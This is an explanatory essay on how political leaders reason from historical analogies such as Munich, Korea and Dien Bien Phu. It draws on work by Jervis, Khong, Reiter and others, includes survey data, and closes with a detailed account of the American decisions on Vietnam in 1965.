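# Historical analogies and formative crises in leaders' political judgment

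## What is a historical analogy, and when has a leader learned too much from one?

A historical analogy is an inference that because two events separated in time are alike in one respect, they are alike in another. Political leaders often reason this way, above all in a crisis, when time is short and no settled policy exists. Comparing the present trouble to 1914 or 1938 implies a view of how grave it is and what to do about it. Historians, political scientists and psychologists have studied the habit closely since the 1970s. Much of their work concerns which past events leaders pick (often ones they lived through, as the political scientist Robert Jervis argued) and whether the comparison shapes a decision or only helps to win support for it. Both questions are easier to examine with a specific case and a way to tell when a person has drawn too much from it.

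### Munich and its lesson

Writers on the subject keep returning to the Munich agreement of 1938. In March of that year Hitler annexed Austria, and the Western powers did not resist. He then turned to Czechoslovakia, where about three million ethnic Germans lived, many in the Sudetenland, a border region. According to the online source collection German History in Documents and Images, the German war minister had drawn up invasion plans as early as June 1937, and the Sudeten German Party began to agitate for autonomy at Hitler's instigation. France had an alliance with Czechoslovakia but would not fight without Britain. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wanted above all to avoid a European war, but war looked certain after the British cabinet refused Hitler's demand to march in on October 1. Then the Italian leader, Benito Mussolini, persuaded Hitler to negotiate, and at the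 end of September Germany, Italy, Britain and France reached an agreement in Munich.

Under the agreement, German troops would occupy the Sudetenland in stages between October 1 and October 10, starting on the date the British cabinet had just rejected. An international commission would fix the final frontier. In return, Hitler gave up any claim to the rest of the country. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the talks and accepted under heavy British and French pressure. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Munich Agreement* records that the country lost its border defenses along with the land. Chamberlain went home and spoke of "peace for our time." In March 1939 Hitler broke the agreement and did away with what remained of Czechoslovakia, and by September Britain and France were at war with Germany.

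The lesson American leaders took from all this was not to appease. Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist best known for a theory of how analogies worked in the American decisions on Vietnam, explains the reasoning in *Beware of Munich* (2021). On this view, Chamberlain's concession encouraged Hitler and made a world war inevitable. It would have been better to threaten force in 1938, even if that meant fighting then, than to face a worse war later.

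Leaders have applied this lesson to a wide range of situations. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994), a review of research on how governments learn, lists Harry Truman on Korea, Anthony Eden on Suez, John Kennedy on Cuba, Lyndon Johnson on Vietnam and George H. W. Bush on the Persian Gulf. In a passage of his memoirs, reproduced in French by the European history archive CVCE, Truman described flying back to Washington in June 1950, just after North Korea had invaded the South. He thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, and how the democracies' passivity had encouraged the aggressor each time. According to the New Statesman, he told an aide, "If we are tough now, they won't take any next steps." Johnson, deciding whether to send a large force to Vietnam, wrote in a private note, "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Khong adds that Senator Mike Mansfield, an old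 friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was nothing like Munich. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* describes how critics of the Trump administration have more recently likened a settlement that leaves eastern Ukraine in Russian hands to the surrender of the Sudetenland.

Eden, as British prime minister, made the fullest version of the argument in 1956, after Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had seized the Suez Canal. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) quotes a letter in which Eden told President Dwight Eisenhower that Hitler had built up his position through a series of planned moves, which most people in Western Europe had excused. Eden called the seizure of the canal "the opening gambit in a planned campaign," this time to drive Western influence out of the Arab countries. He argued that waiting for proof of Nasser's intentions would repeat the mistake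 of 1936, when German troops reentered the Rhineland. Eden's example was not Munich, and Truman's list does not include Munich either, but the name has come to stand for the whole run of unanswered aggressions in the 1930s.

### Source, target and learning

The source of an analogy is the past event a person reasons from, and the target is the present situation. In Eden's letter, the source is Hitler's expansion and the target is Nasser's seizure of the canal. They share an observable feature, which is that a dictator suddenly took something valuable. Eden inferred that they also shared a hidden one, that the act was the start of a series that only early resistance would end. The argument always has the same form: the source had features F and G, the target has F, and so the target has G as well. The Strategist article observes that people reason the same way, with the same weaknesses, when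 they choose where to take a new date for dinner.

An argument of this form can fail in two ways. F may have no real connection with G, as when a dictator seizes a canal without planning a campaign of conquest. Or G may not be true of the source. Khong makes this second objection to the Munich analogy. Its lesson depends on the claim that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler and prevented the Second World War, which nobody observed, because Britain was not firm. Khong thinks this is part of the analogy's appeal, since policymakers can assume that toughness would have had the result they hope for.

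Eden wrote his letter to win American support, and Mumford reads it as an attempt at persuasion, so it is imperfect evidence of what Eden privately thought. Johnson's note to himself is better evidence of his private views. Whether either man learned from the 1930s depends on what counts as learning. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, quotes and adopts Levy's broad definition, under which a person learns when observing and interpreting experience changes their beliefs or their confidence in them, or produces new beliefs, skills or procedures. Levy also separates causal learning, about what leads to what, from diagnostic learning, about what kind of situation or opponent one is facing. Eden needed both a causal belief, that concessions to an aggressor bring further demands, and a diagnostic belief, that Nasser was an aggressor of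 that type.

This definition doesn't require the new belief to be true, though other scholars have wanted it to be. In a survey of five ways researchers use the word "learning," the political psychologist Philip Tetlock includes an "efficiency conception," under which a government has learned only if it has become better at matching its means to its ends. Levy prefers to distinguish changed beliefs from improved ones because the aim is to explain why policies change, and mistaken lessons change policies too. This seems right. If learning had to mean improvement, a leader who took a false lesson from Munich and went to war because of it would have learned nothing, and studies of learning would exclude the episode.

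The broad definition leaves the quality of a lesson to be judged separately. Bar-Siman-Tov, following the political scientist Joseph Nye, holds that whether leaders learn rightly or wrongly is a subjective judgment. "Learning too much" can still mean more than "learning something I dislike," because one can judge the size of the change from old belief to new without first settling which belief is correct.

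### How far one event should move a belief

Levy complains that inferences from experience often affect policy far more than "standard rules of evidence" warrant. The most exact of those rules is Bayes' theorem, a formula from probability theory for how much new evidence should change a belief.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 0.10 probability that some danger is real. An event then occurs that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not: the probability of seeing it is 0.6 in the one case and 0.2 in the other. Imagine a hundred situations like this one. The danger is real in ten of them, and the event occurs in six of those ten. The danger is not real in the other ninety, and the event occurs in eighteen of those. The leader has seen the event, and so must be in one of twenty-four situations, of which six contain a real danger. The new probability is therefore

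(0.6 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

A leader who jumps to 0.9 has overlearned, which means drawing a stronger or more general lesson from an event than the event supports. A leader who stays at 0.10 has underlearned, which means changing a belief less than the event warrants. Odds show how large these errors are. The leader began with odds of 1 to 9 that the danger was real, and the event multiplies those odds by three, giving 3 to 9, or a probability of 0.25. Reaching 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, would take evidence that multiplied the starting odds by 81. Since 81 is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, the leader who jumps to 0.9 has treated one event as if it were four independent events of the same strength. The leader who stays at 0.10 has treated the event as if it were equally likely whether or not the danger was real.

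A strong reaction does not by itself prove overlearning. Suppose a precaution would prevent the harm entirely and costs a fifth as much as the harm would. It is not worth taking if the probability of harm is 0.10, but it is at 0.25. A leader could therefore rightly reverse policy after this event while still thinking the danger three times more likely to be imaginary than real. An unchanged policy also does not show that a leader failed to learn. Bar-Siman-Tov, again drawing on Levy, describes a chain that runs from experience to belief, then to a wish for a new policy, and then through institutions and politics to an actual change. The chain can break at any link. Overlearning and underlearning are faults in beliefs, so the evidence for them has to come from what leaders thought.

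The outcome doesn't settle whether a leader learned too much from an analogy. A leader who leapt to 0.9 misread the evidence even if the danger proves real, and was simply lucky. *History, Learning, and International Relations*, an essay on the website E-International Relations, gives a case in which poor history may have done good. Kennedy had been very impressed by Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a book on the outbreak of the First World War whose argument the essay describes as mistaken, and the book was arguably one reason for his caution over Cuba in 1962.

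Real leaders' beliefs do not come with numerical probabilities, and two honest observers may disagree about whether an event was three times as likely or ten times. The theorem also describes poorly how people think. Levy notes a conceptual problem: in a Bayesian account, only the evidence changes the belief, and the leader's own mental habits explain nothing. That is a serious drawback in a theory of leaders' psychology, but it suits a yardstick meant to measure how far those habits pull a person away from what the evidence supports.

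This yardstick can be applied to Munich even without exact numbers. The events of 1938 and 1939 are what we would expect if concessions always encouraged aggressors. They are also fairly likely if concessions encourage some aggressors and satisfy others, since Hitler could easily have been the kind they encourage. Munich therefore justifies only a modest shift from the second view toward the first. Truman had more than one case to go on, but by his own account each unanswered aggression encouraged the next. Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria were therefore linked, and together they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. It was reasonable to become warier of concessions after the 1930s, but concluding that they always fail, or that Thailand must fall after Vietnam, required much more evidence than that decade provided.

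### Learning about the wrong feature

The calculation works only if the leader has matched the event to the right question. A person can weigh evidence carefully and still draw the wrong lesson by focusing on a feature of the event that did not cause the outcome.

At Munich, Chamberlain made a concession that stripped a small country of its defenses, without giving it a say and before anyone had tested Hitler's promise. Hitler was also an unusual opponent who, according to German History in Documents and Images, came away from this apparent triumph feeling cheated out of a war. If his desire for war mattered most, the lesson is a narrow one about opponents who want to fight, whom concessions will not satisfy and threats may not deter either. It would have little bearing on an opponent with limited aims. The popular lesson rests instead on the concession, which is the part everybody remembers.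 The E-International Relations essay argues that people commonly mistake the salient features of an event for the significant ones. It also objects that the Munich lesson leaves only two choices, appeasement or resistance, when a government might well combine them.

The same essay offers a purer example in the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its border with Germany between the wars. French planners had good evidence from the First World War that defenders on the Western Front held a decisive advantage. Year after year, attacks on well-defended positions had gained little ground and caused enormous casualties. The planners did not exaggerate this advantage, and weighing the record of 1914 to 1918 more carefully would not have changed their minds. Their mistake was to assume that the advantage would carry over to the next war, when it depended on the weapons and tactics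 of the last one. It shrank once attackers could combine tanks, infantry and aircraft, and go around strongpoints.

A leader who overlearns from an event should have changed their beliefs less. Correcting a mistake about which features of the event mattered requires asking whether the outcome would have changed without a given feature. For Munich, the answer depends on the counterfactual that Khong calls unproven, which is one reason people still argue about the lesson. A leader can also make both mistakes about a single event, growing too sure that concessions fail while hardly noticing what came of settling Czechoslovakia's borders without the Czechoslovaks.

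### The later cases in outline

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, with more than three million troops. The two countries had signed a nonaggression pact in August 1939.

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on December 7, 1941, and killed about 2,400 people. The United States declared war on Japan the next day.

Nasser nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal on July 26, 1956. Israel invaded Egypt on October 29, and Britain and France began bombing two days later and landed troops in early November. On November 5 the Soviet government sent both countries notes that alluded to rocket attack. Britain and France stopped fighting late on November 6, under heavy American financial pressure.

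An American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962, and President Kennedy called together a group of advisers that became known as ExComm. On October 22 he announced a naval blockade of the island. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

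## Which past events do leaders remember and reason from?

The invasion of South Korea first reminded Truman of Manchuria, though he could as easily have thought of the many nineteenth-century European wars in which the United States took no interest. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) uses this example to show that an analogy often comes to mind before any careful analysis of the situation, so something else must determine which analogy it is. He offers a first list of possible influences. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) has a chapter on how decision-makers learn from history, and much of the later research starts there.

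### Jervis's four conditions

In the book, Jervis argues that an event most shapes a person's later judgment when they experienced it first-hand, it came early in their adult life or career, it had large consequences for them or their nation, and they know of few other international events that would suggest a different reading. None of these conditions depends on how closely the event resembles the leader's current situation.

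First-hand experience, in the 1968 article, includes the time, energy, ego and position a person had at stake in an event, not just having been alive at the time. An official who worked on getting American troops into South Korea will remember a different war from one who considered using nuclear weapons there, and may draw a different lesson. Jervis expects the effect to be even greater when events prove a person right against many critics. Eden left Chamberlain's government in 1938 over its dealings with the dictators, and the war vindicated him. Jervis thinks this probably made Eden quicker to see a Hitler in other leaders he came into conflict with, including Nasser.

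The case for early adulthood is that young people have few settled beliefs about politics. A great event therefore helps form the beliefs they use to interpret later events, whereas older people interpret the same event through beliefs they already hold. The 1968 list omits age and favors recent events instead. Age and recency can favor different events, since the wars of a sixty-year-old leader's early adulthood are decades old. Truman fits the early-adulthood explanation poorly, because he was 47 when Japan invaded Manchuria, and the war of his own youth was the First World War, in which he commanded an artillery battery. One can still say that the 1930s came early in his national career, since he entered the Senate in 1935. But a condition that covers both youth and the start of a career will fit many cases after the fact, so a fair test has to fix the ages in advance.

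Some experimental evidence suggests that a person's career changes what they see. Jervis describes a study in which advanced students of police administration saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginning students did. Nobody could say which group saw more accurately. Jervis thinks it is equally unclear whether diplomats, whose work may make them quick to suspect aggression, see more accurately than other people. Before the First World War, the permanent officials of the British Foreign Office overestimated Germany's aggressiveness. In the 1930s, people with professional experience of foreign affairs were more common among the opponents of appeasement than among its supporters. Much the same suspicion may have misled the officials before the war and served Britain well in the 1930s.

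### How success and failure mislead

Jervis argues that when a government's policy is followed by a good or bad outcome, people credit or blame the policy mostly because it came first. They pay much less attention to the circumstances that allowed it to work or caused it to fail. When a similar-looking situation arises, they repeat the policy that succeeded or rule out the one that failed, without checking whether those circumstances still hold.

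Part of the reason may be that circumstances are of little use to someone making a decision. The E-International Relations essay proposes that historical explanations get more attention when they stress choices rather than conditions nobody controls, because only choices yield advice. It also proposes that successful lessons name a single cause and omit the conditions under which they apply.

Norway relied on neutrality again after the conditions that had made it work changed. Staying out of the First World War made Norwegians confident that they could stay out of the next one. But neutrality had worked partly because neither side thought the country was worth occupying. By 1940 Germany wanted naval bases on the Norwegian coast and a secure route for Swedish iron ore, and Britain was preparing to cut that route. Germany invaded in April. Norway later gave up neutrality, and Jervis counts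 this experience as an important factor in its decision to join NATO. This second lesson looks much sounder than the first, although Norwegians could have reached it in the same way, by generalizing from the last war.

Jervis uses Gallipoli as an example of people drawing too broad a lesson from a failure. In April 1915 British, French, Australian and New Zealand troops landed on this Turkish peninsula, could not break out from the coast, and withdrew by the following January. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the book's judgment that the British "overgeneralised" and concluded that landings from the sea were unlikely to succeed. But much of what went wrong was particular to the campaign, such as an earlier naval attack that had warned the defenders and the use of open boats to bring many of the troops ashore. The Americans, who had not taken part, saw that new equipment and methods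 might solve such problems, and developed the tactics they later used against Japan.

On this reading, first-hand experience taught the British a stronger and worse lesson than the Americans learned. But American planners between the wars also had a more pressing reason than the British to find out how a landing could work, because they expected that a war with Japan would mean capturing islands across the Pacific. Some of the difference that Jervis attributes to experience may therefore have come from what each country wanted its forces to do.

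### The first comparison that comes to mind

Jervis's conditions would matter little if leaders went through a dozen comparisons before settling on one. The historian Ernest May argued that they do nothing of the kind. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), a study of American policy from the Second World War to Vietnam, May concluded that policymakers ordinarily use history badly. They seize on the first analogy that comes to mind, do not look for others, and do not stop to ask where the one they have might mislead them. (May later worked with Richard Neustadt on methods for doing better.)

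One reason an example can count for too much is what psychologists call availability, the tendency to judge something likely because examples of it come easily to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by asking 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, was more common at the start of English words or in third place. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose the start for most of the letters. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and people judged how common the words were by how easily they came to mind.

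A leader who wonders how often concessions lead to war will think of Munich at once. Few people outside the two countries involved will have heard of a concession that quietly settled a border dispute. The leader's memory is therefore a biased sample, and even careful reasoning from it will give too high an estimate. Jervis makes a related point about Hitler, whose career did not make any later state more likely to be an aggressor but did make statesmen quicker to see one. He is right about the later state but a little hard on the statesmen, who had learned something real about what kinds of leader are possible.

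The evidence is weaker for the claim, common in writing on foreign policy, that vivid events have an especially strong influence on judgment. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, notes that a number of experiments failed to find that vivid information persuades people more, and that one found only that people believe it does. Availability does not depend on vividness, since an event can be easy to recall because it was recent or because people keep mentioning it.

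Failures may also weigh more than successes. Levy remarks that decision-makers always seem to be trying to avoid past failures. In *Bad World* (2018), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney attribute this to a general negativity bias, in which bad news affects attention, memory and learning more than good news does. They argue that this bias leads states to exaggerate threats and learn more from failures than from successes. Jervis gives success a larger role and quotes the saying that "nothing fails like success." The E-International Relations essay reports the finding that people attribute their successes to their own character and their failures to circumstances. That tendency ought to make leaders slow to learn from their own failures.

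Johnson and Tierney argue that people give more weight to bad news about the outside world but to good news about themselves. If so, leaders would learn most readily from other people's failures. The American use of Munich fits this prediction because the failure was British, but Gallipoli does not, because the British overlearned from their own defeat.

### Small states after two world wars

A writer who already knows how things turned out can find examples like these for almost any rule. Dan Reiter, a political scientist, tested the idea on many countries. Small powers in the twentieth century had to decide in peacetime whether to ally with a great power or stay neutral, and each world war had given them experience of one policy or the other. If Jervis is right, they should have kept their policy from the last war if it had served them well and switched if it had not.

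Reiter defined success and failure by rules that did not depend on anyone's later opinion. Neutrality failed if an enemy invaded. Reiter judged alliances by comparing a country's wartime losses with its gains in the peace settlement, both measured in population, and admitted that this measure was crude. A country that wanted a great-power ally but could not find a willing one counted as preferring alliance. Reiter also assumed that each world war wiped out the lessons of earlier wars. The rival explanation was balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states ally against whichever country threatens them most, regardless of what happened in the last war.

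A small power's experience in the previous world war very strongly predicted its choice afterward. The level of threat had only marginal effects, and some of those may have run opposite to what the rival theory predicts. The publisher's summary of Reiter's later book, *Crucible of Beliefs*, says that leaders ignore the level of threat altogether, but the article's statistics do not quite support this. Seven variables besides the two for learning, including measures of threat, together improved the model's fit by 14.8 on a standard test. Chance alone would produce a figure above about 14.1 one time in twenty, so their contribution is small but probably real.

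Belgium was neutral in 1914, but Germany invaded anyway. In 1920 Belgium made a military agreement with France, which fits the theory. In 1936 it went back to neutrality, mainly because of domestic politics, though its experience of the war had not changed. Reiter counts this return to neutrality as a failure of the theory.

The study is good evidence that governments repeat what worked and abandon what did not, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so. A small country learns things from an invasion about its own geography and its neighbors' plans that a figure for military spending may miss, so a government that relied on its experience could have been weighing the threat sensibly. Because Reiter studied countries rather than people, the results cannot show whether a leader's age during the war, or having taken part in it, made a difference.

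### Generations and the choice of analogy

The idea that youth matters most predates Jervis. In 1928 the sociologist Karl Mannheim argued that people hold on to what they learn from events they live through, above all between about 17 and 25. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 let researchers test this on Americans, who argued that autumn over whether Saddam Hussein was another Hitler or Kuwait another Vietnam. Americans who were 70 at the time had been about 20 during the Second World War, and those who were 42 had been about 20 at the height of the fighting in Vietnam.

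Howard Schuman and Cheryl Rieger used the debate in *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* (1992), adding questions to a monthly telephone survey of random numbers across the continental United States. The interviews ran from October 1990 to February 1991, some before the bombing began on January 16 and some after, according to the record of their publicly archived data (Schuman and Rieger 1993). Before the war, people did tend to prefer the analogy from their own youth. It is less clear whether this affected their view of the war itself. *Generational Memory and the Critical Period* combines nine American surveys from 1985 to 2010 with others from six more countries. It largely supports Mannheim on which past events people recall, but finds mixed evidence on their attitudes toward the Gulf War and the later invasion of Iraq.

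That later invasion allowed a sharper test. Schuman and Corning (2006), in *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, asked 4,068 adults in five states in December 2004 whether the Iraq war was more like the Second World War or more like Vietnam. About 60 percent said Vietnam, 31 percent said the Second World War, and the rest were unsure. The researchers took 1968 as the peak of the Vietnam War and treated people born from 1939 to 1956, who were then between 12 and 29, as the generation in its formative years. Leaving out the unsure, the percentages who chose Vietnam were:

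| | Born before 1939 | Born 1939–1956 | Born after 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 43.5 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Independents and others | 79.7 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Democrats | 88.6 | 89.4 | 78.5 |

People who were young adults during the war (the middle column) differed little from those who were older. The differences are small, inconsistent in direction and not statistically significant. Answers differed instead by whether people had lived through the war at any age past early childhood. A second survey, of 1,019 people in Ohio the following July, gave the same result. This supports Jervis's view of experience but counts against a special role for youth, at least for this kind of question.

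Only about 11 percent of the people the pollsters tried to reach took part, although the paper gives reasons to think this did not distort the main result. The effect of having lived through Vietnam is also hard to separate from the effect of being older. In a Pew poll from February 2005, men of 50 and over were slightly more willing than younger men to keep troops in Iraq, by 66 percent to 62, which is some evidence against the idea that young men find war more appealing.

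Schuman and Corning suggest that having been young during an event matters more when people must think of one unaided than when an interviewer offers them two to choose from. If that holds for leaders too, events from their early adulthood should have the most influence on analogies they think of on their own, as Truman did with Manchuria, and less once advisers have suggested several comparisons.

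Party made a far bigger difference than age. With other characteristics held constant, having lived through Vietnam multiplied the odds of choosing the Vietnam analogy by 1.6, while being a Democrat rather than a Republican multiplied them by about 8. Many people probably decided what they thought of the Iraq war first and then picked the past war to match. Jervis wrote in a footnote to the 1968 article that views about the present also influence how people interpret history.

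## What did analogies do in the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965?

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, concluded that American officials used analogies to work out what to do in Vietnam as well as to defend their decisions. If officials had decided what they wanted first and then picked a past war to match, analogies would not explain what the government did. Khong studied how the United States came to fight a ground war in Vietnam, using declassified documents and his own interviews with many of the officials involved. He argued that analogies to the Korean War, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu can account for what they chose.

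Communist North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. An American-led force under General Douglas MacArthur drove the invaders out and kept going north toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. China then sent in a huge army, and the war ended in 1953 close to where it had begun. South Korea survived, but about 36,000 Americans had died.

France was meanwhile fighting to keep its colony in Vietnam. In May 1954 the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, overran the French base at Dien Bien Phu. A conference in Geneva then divided the country into a communist North, governed from Hanoi, and a non-communist South, governed from Saigon. By 1965 the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by Hanoi, were close to defeating the Saigon government.

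### Six uses of the Korean War

Khong lists six tasks for which policymakers use an analogy. They use it to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a response. Once they have several options, they also use it to predict whether each would succeed, judge whether it is morally right and look for its dangers.

An official who saw Vietnam as another Korea would define the situation as an attack by a communist state on its neighbor. In an April 1965 speech, Johnson called this the "first reality" of the war and said that the North's goal was "total conquest," though he granted that some South Vietnamese had joined in the attack on their own government. George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, saw a civil war. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, a memorandum for the president, Ball (1965) warned that American combat troops would turn it into a war between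 the United States and much of the South's own population. This definition matters because outside troops can throw back an invader but may only make enemies in a civil war.

The other five tasks follow from it fairly directly. Truman had believed that an unanswered attack on South Korea would lead to others, so an official reasoning from Korea would think that much more than South Vietnam was at stake. He would favor sending American troops, and he would think they would probably succeed because they had saved South Korea. He would also think it right to send them, because the South was the victim of an attack, but he would see a danger that China would intervene again.

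The lesson of the 1930s had contributed to the disaster in Korea that officials in 1965 took as a warning about China. Khong recounts that when MacArthur's superiors told him China might enter the war if he went too far north, he protested that stopping short of the Yalu would be appeasement, like Britain's of Hitler.

A person can accept some of these inferences and doubt others. At a White House meeting on July 21, 1965, Johnson said he was troubled by whether Westerners could ever win a war in Asia and by how to fight under the direction of a government that changed every month. Both doubts were about the chances of success, and he still believed South Vietnam was worth defending.

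### The options and how each analogy ranked them

In January 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that existing policy was failing. Bundy wrote that he and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, could no longer carry out their instructions in silence and let him think they saw "real hope in them." Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March. By June, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, officials recognized that bombing alone would not bring Hanoi to negotiate. The Saigon government had fallen again, and officials expected an offensive that would cut the South in two. McNamara proposed adding about 100,000 troops to the 75,000 already there or on their way, and calling up 235,000 reservists.

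Johnson listed five options in his memoir, *The Vantage Point* (1971). He could try to bomb the North into submission with the Strategic Air Command, the heavy bomber force. He could withdraw, or hold on with the troops already there. He could put the country on a war footing, with a large call-up of reserves and a declared emergency, or he could give the commanders the troops they wanted without those measures.

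Khong checks each analogy against the options to see which ones its lessons favor and which they rule out. For Johnson's list the results are roughly these:

| Option | Reasoning from Munich | Reasoning from Korea | Reasoning from Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive bombing | Acceptable | Could bring in China | Would not cure Saigon's weakness |
| Withdrawal | Worst | Gives up a country that troops could save | Best |
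| Present force | Too weak | Too weak | Delays defeat |
| More troops on a war footing | Acceptable | Could bring in China | Makes defeat costlier |
| More troops, without a war footing | Acceptable | Best | Makes defeat costlier |

The Munich analogy rules out withdrawal but gives no reason to prefer one way of fighting to another. An official who thought only of Munich might well have favored the most forceful option. The Korean analogy rules out every option except the one Johnson chose. Khong's most original claim is that the Korean analogy explains the form of the intervention as well as the decision to intervene. He makes a similar argument about the bombing, which Johnson increased in stages although some advisers wanted to hit the North hard from the start.

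There is good evidence that officials had China's intervention in Korea in mind. In May 1964 Johnson told Bundy, in a phone call he was secretly taping, that it looked as if they were getting into "another Korea." In his memoir he wrote that he wanted to resist aggression without being drawn into a major war, and that a large reserve call-up would have sounded threatening to China and the Soviet Union. In *Notes of Meeting*, the official record of the July 21 meeting published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, McNamara worried that the American buildup might look to Hanoi like preparation for an invasion of the North. Bundy said the administration's public statements would make clear it was not. American ground forces never invaded North Vietnam, as one would expect if officials remembered China's intervention in Korea.

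But American officials had reasons to fear China apart from the Korean analogy. China bordered North Vietnam and had tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. Someone who had never heard of the Korean War would still have seen a risk, though perhaps a smaller one, since China's intervention in Korea had shown that it might actually fight. The analogy explains the decision not to invade the North much better than it explains the decision not to mobilize the reserves. Truman had called up reservists in 1950 and declared a national emergency that December. Although he declared the emergency only after the Chinese had attacked, an official copying Korea closely could still have recommended the mobilization that Johnson rejected.

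### The French comparison

In an interview that Columbia University has put online, Ball traced his concern about Vietnam partly to having worked with the French during "their agonies in Dien Bien Phu." He also attacked the Korean analogy directly in a long memorandum of October 1964. He pointed out that the United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government, against an army of about 100,000 that crossed a border all at once. It had no such mandate in South Vietnam, which hardly had a government and faced slow infiltration rather than an invasion.

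Bundy compared the French and American wars in Vietnam in a memorandum to Johnson on June 30, 1965, which the website Digital History reproduces as *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*. Its subject line ended "A Useful Analogy?" Bundy wrote that France had been trying to restore colonial rule against a movement for national independence and never offered the Vietnamese a non-communist independence, while the United States was there at the request of successive governments in Saigon. The French public had turned against its war, governments in Paris were unstable, and the National Assembly would not let conscripts serve in Indochina. A Harris poll two days before the memorandum had found that 62 percent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of Vietnam. Bundy concluded that despite "superficial similarities" the two situations were not fundamentally alike.

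The memorandum is serious, and much of it is accurate. Its main weakness is that Bundy compared France after seven years of fighting with the United States near the start of its ground war, and then counted French weariness as a difference between the two countries. The useful question was whether American opinion would hold up over a war as long as France's. Ball raised it three weeks later, when he showed Johnson a chart relating casualties in Korea to public support for that war, which had leveled off at 50 percent.

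Bundy's military figures have the same fault. In 1953 the French and their local allies had 470,000 men against 350,000 Viet Minh, or about 1.3 to 1. In June 1965 the Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 against perhaps 194,000 Viet Cong, or about 1.6 to 1. The 1965 figures omit an army of over 300,000 in North Vietnam. On July 21 Johnson asked what would stop Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, from matching another 100,000 Americans with 100,000 of his own men. Adding 100,000 to each side lowers the ratio to about 1.4 to 1, close to the French ratio. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that bigger enemy units would be easier to destroy.

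Bundy also answered a different reading of the French war from Ball's. Bundy stressed that the Americans had options the French had lost by 1954, and he told the July meeting that the United States was not going to be "thrown out." Ball agreed, but he worried that "we get bogged down and don't win," because the Viet Cong could avoid battle, as the Viet Minh had often done, and wait for the Americans to tire. When Ball asked about this, Wheeler said that constant harassment would force the enemy to fight somewhere. McNamara admitted that nobody knew what tactics the Viet Cong would use against 175,000 Americans. Bundy had shown that the United States was unlikely to suffer its own Dien Bien Phu, but he had barely addressed Ball's argument about a long war.

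### Why Ball failed to persuade

Part of the reason is that Ball's colleagues had a different past. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when North Korea invaded. He saw Korea as a success he had helped bring about and Dien Bien Phu as a French defeat. This fits Jervis's emphasis on first-hand experience, which applies equally to Ball, who may have been right about Vietnam because he happened to have worked with the French.

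People also interpret new information through the analogy they already hold, and Khong uses this finding from psychology to explain why bad news from Vietnam changed so few minds. Ball saw the collapse of one Saigon government after another as evidence that there was nothing solid to defend, as the French had found, but someone who expected another Korea could conclude that the South needed more American help quickly. On July 21 Lodge, whom Johnson was sending back to Saigon as ambassador, said that the United States need not take the government there seriously and should do what it thought necessary regardless.

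Ball's recommendation was hard to accept in any case. He wanted to offer Saigon terms it could not agree to, so that it would ask the Americans to leave, and he said openly that South Vietnam would then come under Hanoi's control. Johnson asked whether other countries would call the United States a "paper tiger" for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball thought it would look worse for the world's strongest power to fail against guerrillas. Johnson wrote in his memoir that most of those present shared Ball's anxieties but feared the results of withdrawal more. If so, the French analogy had persuaded them about the chances of success, one of Khong's tasks, but not about the stakes.

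This fits the documents better than the older view that Johnson was certain both that he had to intervene and that American troops would win. Newly opened records have led historians to question that view, according to Not Even Past, a history website at the University of Texas. At the July meeting, McNamara and Wheeler argued that the existing force would only "let us lose slowly." Wheeler put the chance of more North Vietnamese troops coming south at fifty-fifty. If officials had relied on Korea to predict success, they would probably have been more optimistic.

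### Were the analogies more than justification?

Officials who used analogies only to sell a policy would have little use for them in private. Khong therefore compares what they said in public with what they said and wrote among themselves, and counts the analogies they used most often in each setting between 1950 and 1966. The same events come up behind closed doors. Johnson told reporters on July 28 that Munich had taught Americans that success only feeds the appetite of aggression. A week earlier Lodge had told the meeting that staying out risked a third world war, and had compared it to "our indolence at Munich." (A better-known version, which Khong quotes, has Lodge asking "Can't we see the similarity," but both come from notes by one of Johnson's aides, Jack Valenti, and neither is a recording.)

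Even in a closed meeting, however, speakers may be trying to persuade the others present. Lodge spoke after Bundy and Rusk had already argued against Ball, and he was trying to win the argument. Johnson's private note about Munich and Bundy's June memorandum are better evidence. Bundy was busy, and he would hardly have written a long private paper against the French comparison if he thought analogies had no influence on the president.

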